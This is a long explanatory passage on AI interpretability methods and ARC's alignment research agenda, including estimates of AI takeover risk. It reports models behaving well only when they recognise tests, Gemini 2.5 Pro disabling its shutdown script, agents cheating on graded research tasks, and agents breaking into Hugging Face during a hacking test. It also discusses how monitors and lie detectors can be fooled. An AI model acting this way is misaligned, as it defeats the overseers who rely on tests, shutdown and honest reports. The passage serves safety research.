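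Anthropic's natural language autoencoder does not need known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The first receives an activation h, a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and produces a list ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small, so a description scores well if the second model can use it to reconstruct the activation accurately.

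Both models first learn from summaries of text. The descriptions then account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%. Two models trained together might develop a private code that people misread. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

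The descriptions have led to at least one confirmed discovery. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Long before it did so, the descriptions of its activations mentioned that the user's first language might be Russian. Anthropic's researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

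Researchers have also used the method to detect when a model represents that it is being tested but doesn't mention it. Nobody can check these readings directly, but they changed in the expected direction when the researchers made test scenarios more realistic, and they were much more common in tests than in real use.

In a harder test, AI agents had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents given these descriptions did better than agents with other tools. The technology site Noqta (2026) reports success rates of 12–15% with the descriptions and under 3% without them. If these second-hand figures are right, the descriptions help a great deal, but agents using them still usually miss the motive.

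Many specific claims in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a historical work that the passage never mentions. Broad claims about the topic are more reliable, as are claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model is planning that way.

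### Training networks to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they used gradient descent to search for the smallest set of units that kept the loss at 0.15 with all other units fixed at their averages. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with a similar loss on the training data. Switching off only the units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

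One circuit determines whether a piece of text is closed with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another records which kind it is. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's information to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and the researchers used it to predict the network's mistakes. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.18. Two open brackets among eight symbols give an average of 0.25, so the network correctly writes two closing brackets. In a longer list, two open brackets among 20 symbols give an average of only 0.1, so the researchers expected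 the network to write one closing bracket when two were needed. They also expected an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment to make the network write two when one was needed. The whole network made both mistakes, and ordinary networks of similar ability also made the first.

A program found these circuits, and people then interpreted them. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about one researcher-day on each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later tested a procedure for explaining single weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse networks have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary networks.

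Sparse networks require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability. At that rate, the sparse equivalent of a $100 million training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models. They have begun to train sparse networks alongside ordinary ones, along with a learned translation between the two sets of activations. A circuit in the sparse network can then suggest what the ordinary one is doing. In an early test, they changed the sparse network's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated the change into an ordinary network's activations, which made that network much more likely to write the other kind.

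### Agents that run the experiments

Interpreting a circuit requires someone to form a hypothesis, design an experiment and revise the hypothesis. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave this task to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. For each component of a known circuit, the agent could look at attention patterns, read intermediate results as predictions of the next word, and replace the component's value with its value on another prompt. It averaged 14 tool calls per component before settling on a description. Claude then grouped components that seemed to have the same function.

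The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether the agent's descriptions of six circuits matched published human analyses. The agent did fairly well, though its descriptions rarely matched completely. Overall, it did no better than Claude did answering once from a fixed set of experimental results.

A closer look revealed problems with the comparison itself:

- Some of the human answers were doubtful. One published analysis describes a certain attention head as attending to the previous word, but on 150 other passages the previous word received the most attention only 42% of the time.
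- Claude had memorised at least one of the circuits. Without running any experiments, it could list the heads in the circuit for choosing between two names, and say what each does. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered this circuit.
- Claude could guess a plausible mechanism for some other tasks from the prompts alone.

To find out how much the Claude agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into its experimental results. Its accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled data made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so the agent was using the experiments to some extent. Its steady accuracy at lower noise levels could mean that it relied on memory or that it recognised the real pattern through the noise.

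The team also proposed a score that needs no human answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output. The score measures how well a grouping puts interchangeable heads together, and ranges from −1 to 1. The table shows average scores for five of the six circuits.

| Task | Random groups | Human experts | Agent | Single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
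| Choosing a name (GPT-2) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Choosing a name (Pythia) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Completing acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Naming an object's colour | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automated systems beat random grouping on every task, so they found some real structure. The experts usually did better, but their scores were still low, and on the colour task they scored about the same as the automated systems. Agreement with experts would be a weak standard on that task even if no answers had been in the training data.

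### Different accounts that pass the same tests

Suppose a network contains two copies of a mechanism, and either one can do a task alone. Each copy passes the test of sufficiency, as do both together, but neither copy alone passes the test of necessity, because the network still works without it. So a researcher can't use these tests to determine which copy is "the" circuit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed that this kind of ambiguity is common in small networks. They trained multilayer perceptrons on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. In every case, several explanations met the field's usual standards. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also matched the network's internal steps when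 the researchers intervened on them. Larger networks might have fewer such ambiguities relative to their size, but nobody can check this by listing all the candidates.

Having several valid explanations is a problem when they agree on the tested inputs but disagree elsewhere. If they all make the same predictions, it need not be a problem, and any of them would do for estimating an average. In their work on addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought that one feature stood for "the sum ends in 5", because of the text that followed it. It was actually active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The two descriptions agree on 36 + 59 but not on 37 + 58. The researchers caught the error because addition is simple enough to check every pair of two-digit numbers. They point out that the same check is impossible for, for example, dozens of features related to refusing requests.

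They also tested whether their graphs predict the effects of interventions. The strength of the connection between two features in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect that switching off the earlier feature had on the later one. When they disturbed the real model and the system behind the graph in the same way, the results were fairly similar one layer later but diverged substantially over many layers.

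### What improves with more computing power

More computation improves whatever the score measures. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, and more capable models write better descriptions of neurons. For natural language autoencoders, the share of variance the descriptions explain rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If going from 60% to 70% took ten times as much training, going from 70% to 80% would take ten times as much again.

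Qualities that the score doesn't reward improve less reliably. As the autoencoders trained, their descriptions became more informative, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same and the writing got worse. Larger dictionaries have narrower features, so a person has to group related ones by hand. For example, Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger dictionaries were also slightly worse at predicting the effects of interventions. Letting Claude choose its own experiments did not consistently improve its descriptions of circuits, though better agents may change this.

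ARC's search for advice would have the same difficulty, because a score based on sampled inputs doesn't measure accuracy about failures too rare to appear in the sample.

### What remains unexplained

The shortcomings of these methods are measured in different ways, so no single figure shows how much of a language model's behaviour they explain. One method leaves out a fifth of the variation in some layers' outputs, and another is uninformative on three quarters of prompts. An explanation can also reproduce most of an activation but miss a small component that determines the answer.

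The unexplained part is also unevenly distributed. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for harmful software. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. The dictionary was least useful on an unusual input because it had learned mainly from ordinary text. Attacks and rare failures tend to involve such inputs, so an average score probably overstates how well the method explains the cases that matter most for safety.

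In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the part of a network, of a given size, that best reproduces the network's output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next words. This suggests another reason for caution, because an account of that part could do well on a test based only on the most likely word without explaining much about how the network produces unlikely ones.

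### Whether a better score would be enough

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary that perfectly reconstructed every activation in the training data could use different mechanisms from the original model and behave differently on other inputs. Even if the mechanisms were the same, developers would have replaced one huge network with another. To find out how often it produces a forbidden output, they would still have to run it on samples or use an estimator that calculates the frequency from the network's structure. Better feature labels would make the network easier to read but would not provide that estimator.

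Such a dictionary might still help with the camera problem, because it might contain a feature like Christiano's imaginary neuron for a person in front of the camera. Developers would need to know that this feature tracked the person rather than the expected footage, and that it would still do so if someone tampered with the camera. Current tests can establish what the feature tracks on familiar inputs, but the refusal example suggests that it is much harder to establish what it would track after tampering.

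The bracket-counting circuit comes closest to what ARC wants because researchers could use the mechanism to predict failures on new inputs, which mattered more than the readable labels. But people worked out the explanation by hand, for one simple task in a network designed to be easy to interpret.

Gao and colleagues suggest that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". That would limit any method that relies on people reading its results, however much computation it used. It would not by itself refute ARC's approach, which allows an explanation to be as long as the network, but ARC would have to find that explanation without readable accounts to guide it.

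## What alignment plans keep if automatic explanation fails

If programs cannot explain neural networks, what developers lose depends on why. A network might do some things for no reason. The reasons might exist but take too long to find, either in a few difficult networks or in the ordinary ones that developers train. A search might succeed but need far more computation than training did. Or a program might explain how often a network predicts a safe-looking scene but be unable to tell a real scene from a fake one.

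| What goes wrong | What it destroys | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Some behaviours have no explanation | the promise to account for everything a network does | estimates for the behaviours that have explanations |
| No method works on every network | guarantees that hold whatever training produces | methods that work on the networks people actually train |
| No method works on typical trained networks | ARC's plan to estimate risk from weights, and full reverse-engineering of ordinary networks | testing, monitoring, changes to training, and networks designed to be easy to explain |
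| Explanations take far more computation than training | explaining the largest models as they train | explanations of smaller models |
| Mechanisms can't be told apart | mechanistic anomaly detection, and other alarms for tampering that must work on any model | estimates of how often an investigation would find something wrong |

An unexplained behaviour matters most when developers rely on it. Suppose a network refuses dangerous requests in every test, but nothing in its structure accounts for this. Developers would have no reason to expect refusals on new kinds of input, except the hope that these resemble the tested ones. They could still retrain the network until a program found a reason for the refusals.

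A proof that no method works on every network would end the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) hope of a "decisive solution". In his December 2022 essay for ARC, Christiano defines this as a set of robust assumptions about machine learning, a proof that a method has certain properties under those assumptions, and a convincing argument that these properties remove the known reasons to fear that AI will deliberately disempower people. He thought it plausible that such solutions exist, but expected most of ARC's impact to come from other results. He wrote that if a decisive solution were clearly impossible, ARC should change how it does research, and he would see a strong case for moving to experiments.

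High costs would limit how large a model developers can explain. If explaining a model takes 1,000 times as much computation as training it, a developer with $100 million to spend on explanations can explain only a model that cost $100,000 to train. Such a model might be useful as a trusted monitor for a larger one, though the larger one might be able to fool it.

It may be hard to tell which of these problems researchers have run into, because in most cases they would search for an explanation and find nothing useful. Small networks can help. The 432-parameter network in ARC's AlgZoo collection takes so little computation to train that researchers can easily use a million times as much to explain it. ARC's failure to explain it so far is therefore not just due to limited computation, though it might still mean only that nobody has thought of the right method.

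### Christiano's consolation prizes

In the same essay, Christiano asked what would be left if ARC could define explanations and use them, but could not find them for every model. He called this condition "a big if". He listed four "consolation prizes": methods that find explanations in practice, solutions to the rest of the problem, a precise goal for interpretability, and known cases where explanation is hard.

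A proof that no method can explain every network wouldn't rule out methods that work in practice, because developers don't need to explain networks that nobody trains. Practical methods would be ruled out if no search could find explanations for typical trained networks. ARC doesn't have such methods for realistic networks yet, since its best algorithms predict the average outputs of random ones. Success could also have a drawback, because, as a reader of *Returning to ARC* pointed out, anyone with a greatly compressed explanation of how an AI system does something could probably use it to build a more efficient system.

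Solving the rest of the problem would be valuable even if people had to find each explanation by hand, because a program could check the explanation and use it to raise alarms. But this part of the plan has made little progress since 2022, and ARC has mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection. If mechanisms can't be told apart, there may be no general way to build the alarm.

A precise goal would still be useful after almost any failure, because researchers could use it to tell that they were failing. Christiano hoped that such a goal would show whether interpretability was good enough in practice, even if it wasn't good enough in every possible situation. ARC has partly achieved this. Anyone can compare an estimator's error with that of sampling that uses the same amount of computation, and Christiano said in 2026 that ARC's fairly precise idea of "explain" makes it obvious that its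 work on the AlgZoo networks is unfinished.

However, this comparison requires a known answer, which a very large sample provides for an AlgZoo network but not for a catastrophe that happens once in 10^18 runs. Researchers could build test networks with failures of known frequency, but they would have to assume that a method that predicts planted failures also predicts unplanted ones.

If automatic explanation fails, the most certain benefit is a set of known hard cases, because the failure itself would produce them. Their value depends on how closely they resemble real networks. Developers would learn little about a language model from a cryptographic puzzle. They would learn more from a small, ordinarily trained network that every attempt had failed to explain, and other researchers could easily work on it too.

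If mechanisms turned out to be indistinguishable in general, Christiano's other option was for ARC to stop trying to distinguish arbitrary mechanisms and look for special structure in the difference between actions that keep people safe and actions that only make them look safe. For example, an action that fools 20 sensors may not fool a 21st that the planner didn't know about, whereas people who are safe should look safe on any working sensor. Developers could check this without explaining the network. But a sufficiently capable system might anticipate the extra sensor, so this option gives up much of the generality that made ARC's approach attractive.

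### Has the difficulty only moved?

One objection to these prizes is that ARC may have put the whole difficulty of alignment into the step of "finding explanations", in which case solving the other steps would achieve nothing. Christiano raised this objection himself and compared shifting the difficulty in this way to a shell game, in which a trickster keeps moving a hidden object between cups.

Christiano's main reply was that once researchers can formalise and use explanations, finding them becomes a well-posed search problem, because a program can score any candidate. Discussions of alignment have traditionally focused on philosophical difficulties that stop people from defining what they want. He argued that turning alignment into a definite search problem deals with part of the difficulty, even if the search proves intractable.

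This reply is stronger now than it was in 2022, because AI agents have become good at improving whatever a program can score. Anthropic researchers set agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, which uses a weaker model's judgements to train a stronger one. They concluded that automated research is already practical when a program can grade the outcome, and that the main bottleneck is now designing the right measures. Their agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not anticipated. ARC is hiring a lead to automate as much of its work as possible, so a reliable score for explanations would be very useful to it.

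But Christiano's reply depends on a score that ARC does not yet have. A well-defined search can also remain hard for a very long time, as with finding the factors of a 600-digit number. And the philosophical difficulty he mentions is defining what people want, which a definition of "explanation" doesn't do. ARC leaves that to a catastrophe detector or some other judge of a model's outputs. His reply is a good answer to the charge that ARC would have gained nothing, but it doesn't show that the search is the only difficulty left.

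### Interpretability judged by practical tasks

Some researchers have already stopped aiming for complete explanations. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team's leader, Nanda, argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should start from a concrete safety goal and choose a proxy task, meaning something they can measure on today's models to show progress towards that goal.

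His main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but this was because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so 8% may not be the true rate. But the researchers learned, without explaining how the model recognises tests, that the 0% was misleading.

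Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse dictionaries, which it judged by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with few active features. The team later felt it had learned little from this, because nobody could say how small the error needed to be. It learned more from practical tasks. The team had predicted that a classifier built on dictionary features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. It still finds dictionaries useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

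The team now tries the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found it confused about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

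Methods like these would still work after any failure in the table, at least on current models, but a proxy task may not measure what matters. The DeepMind team itself warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and then miss strategic deception. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda recorded in July 2025, suggests that recognising 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help us get by, if other techniques fill the gaps. That would still miss about a fifth of the model's reasoning, and a deceptive model might hide its most important reasoning there.

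### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse transformers, defends the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer. With a proper debugger, the programmer can suddenly see that many assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future AI systems may be very different from present ones.

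Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding even though nobody has a watertight definition of it. For example, they could replace a network's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and check whether the network still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures he and his colleagues can think of, so researchers use weaker measures and gradually make them stricter. Gao's next target is a fully interpretable model comparable to GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which he hopes will teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

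One commenter argues that people can't fully understand an AI system because it learns more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Someone who looked up only the details relevant to one question would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. ARC's explanations don't have to fit in a person's memory, but they too must include everything important. If no method can find such explanations for typical networks, Gao's goal is also unattainable for those networks. That would leave him with the costly option of training networks to be interpretable.

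Another commenter argues that full understanding could ultimately achieve more than partial methods. Training a model to lower a warning signal also rewards hiding whatever triggers the signal. Full understanding might be more robust to such hiding, because researchers who understood the cause could correct it directly. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two camps. It agrees with the pragmatists that research must be grounded in actual behaviour and data, but argues that both sides miss something.

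Practical methods have the better record so far. But they are least reliable when a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, and this is where full understanding would help most. The low odds of achieving full understanding justify putting fewer researchers on it, but not abandoning it.

### Shaping how training generalises

Developers can also try to influence how a model behaves on new inputs by changing its training, which doesn't require explaining the finished network. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the central approach as finding details of training that don't make a model less competitive, learning how they affect its behaviour on other inputs, and adjusting those details. For example, developers might change the training tasks or add documents that describe the intended behaviour.

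This approach works only if such details affect what a model learns. Very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange it, and in that case Christiano expects all of these methods to fail together. Three methods that each had a 30% chance of failing would all fail 2.7% of the time if their failures were independent, but 30% of the time if the failures had a single cause.

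By contrast, ARC's plan to train against an estimated risk would include behaviour on untested inputs in the loss. Christiano thinks this would probably work even if ordinary training always produced models that behaved well just to score well. If automatic explanation fails, developers lose this option, and he knows of no other backup he considers as promising.

Alignment plans would still have monitoring, but Christiano says that even optimists about monitoring expect it to break down eventually. At some point, people advised by AI systems they don't trust may be unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. A reader was more pessimistic about the whole field. He or she described most alignment work as adding training environments "vaguely associated with good behavior" and saw no deployed technique that could work on much more capable systems. Christiano disagreed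 about the odds but did not argue the point in detail.

### Fixing failures without explaining them

Developers can sometimes correct a failure without knowing its cause. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this for ten kinds of failure, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, and tested each method on a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. They repeated this for up to 48 hours, sharing their results.

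A program scored each method on three to five benchmarks by the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved, (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline). Raising a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, counts as 0.75. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

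The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they helped in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Improving the score on only one benchmark did not produce results that generalised. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

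They chose failures that benchmarks can already measure, and contrasted these with problems that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. An earlier version on Anthropic's site is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better. All the tests judge what a model says or does, so a model that behaved well only because it recognised the tests could get a perfect score.

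Using agents on problems without a reliable score could be much riskier. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the agents' work would contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Optimisation would favour the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents with the same weights and training data might also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that they were right.

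### The odds in 2026

Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers won't be able to use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He still sees risk in the other 70–80%, because developers might not apply the methods well enough even if they work in principle. If the methods do break down, people might still avoid a takeover by finding new ones or agreeing not to build systems they can't control.

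His estimate that ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals requires three achievements before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete:

- ARC must be able to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently.
- Its methods must also work for models trained on real-world data.
- Its estimates must be accurate enough to answer questions that sampling can't.

If ARC's success were independent of whether existing methods break down, its plan would be both needed and ready in only 2–3% of cases. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years, including smaller benefits, will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current value, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

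Christiano thinks researchers should prepare now because efforts to delay dangerous AI would probably gain them only months or years, and they would have to spend much of that time on emergencies. He doesn't expect researchers to learn much from watching existing methods fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Christiano argues that going from a model that does this for reward to one that would try to take over the US government would require no conceptually surprising change.

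Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC would recognise a failure within 6 to 12 months, because ARC is now pursuing a specific and falsifiable technical bet. He does not predict that ARC will succeed if no failure has appeared by then. Better advice might always exist, so ARC's researchers will have to judge when they have failed often enough to stop.

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, gave an older version of the ambitious plan roughly a 0% chance of working, and recalled that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He was nervous about sounding overconfident, but said that with so much at stake, any higher figure would have persuaded him to stay. He saw a decent chance that ARC would produce a useful technique along the way, as earlier interpretability research produced sparse dictionaries. If ARC produced only results of this kind, he thought people should judge them by the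 same standards as other interpretability research, without penalising ARC for having had a larger plan.

One ARC researcher replied that the best argument for the work is that a formal framework researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if nobody can yet say exactly what. The researcher placed this argument between expecting the full plan to succeed and hoping for an accidental discovery. But it depends on finding explanations for at least some realistic networks, so it would fail if every method failed on typical ones.

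### What a complete explanation would leave open

Even with a complete explanation of a network, developers would still need to work out which behaviour counts as aligned. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to cancel all of Friday's appointments, including a hospital visit. An explanation could show exactly why the assistant cancels the visit or asks about it first, but the right choice depends on what the user meant, what they had forgotten and how much freedom they want the assistant to have. The network's weights don't contain this information.

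A reader of *Returning to ARC* argued that alignment is a relation between a system, the people it serves and the situation, so an action that helps in one case can harm in another. The reader accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system had read data it should not have, concealed information or taken an irreversible step without confirmation. But people would still have to decide which properties matter.

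Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accept that they need something to align a model to. In a 2026 account for ARC, Mike Winer describes this target as a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world, though it may be too slow to use in practice. He doesn't expect a short list of rules to capture morality. He prefers an AI system that helps users stay safe and learn about the world according to their present preferences, and leaves hard questions to their later judgement.

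A system could exploit this arrangement by influencing the users' judgement instead of improving their lives. Winer thinks ARC's tools would have to distinguish these two ways of earning approval. This is the camera problem with a person's opinion in place of the footage. He considers it the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, and expects it to be years before ARC can test methods for solving it.

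Christiano says a question has a precise meaning if it concerns only a computation. Precision is harder when the question concerns something nobody can define well, such as the presence of a diamond. He would like to define a diamond's presence as the property that causes certain regularities in what people observe, but he calls this idea "far from a complete story".

This gap matters less for preventing catastrophes than for serving people well. Developers don't need a theory of morality to decide that an AI system shouldn't seize control of a data centre, so an estimator that predicted such events would be valuable even if nobody had settled what users want from an assistant. But it would protect people only from the kinds of harm its developers had defined or their catastrophe detector could recognise.
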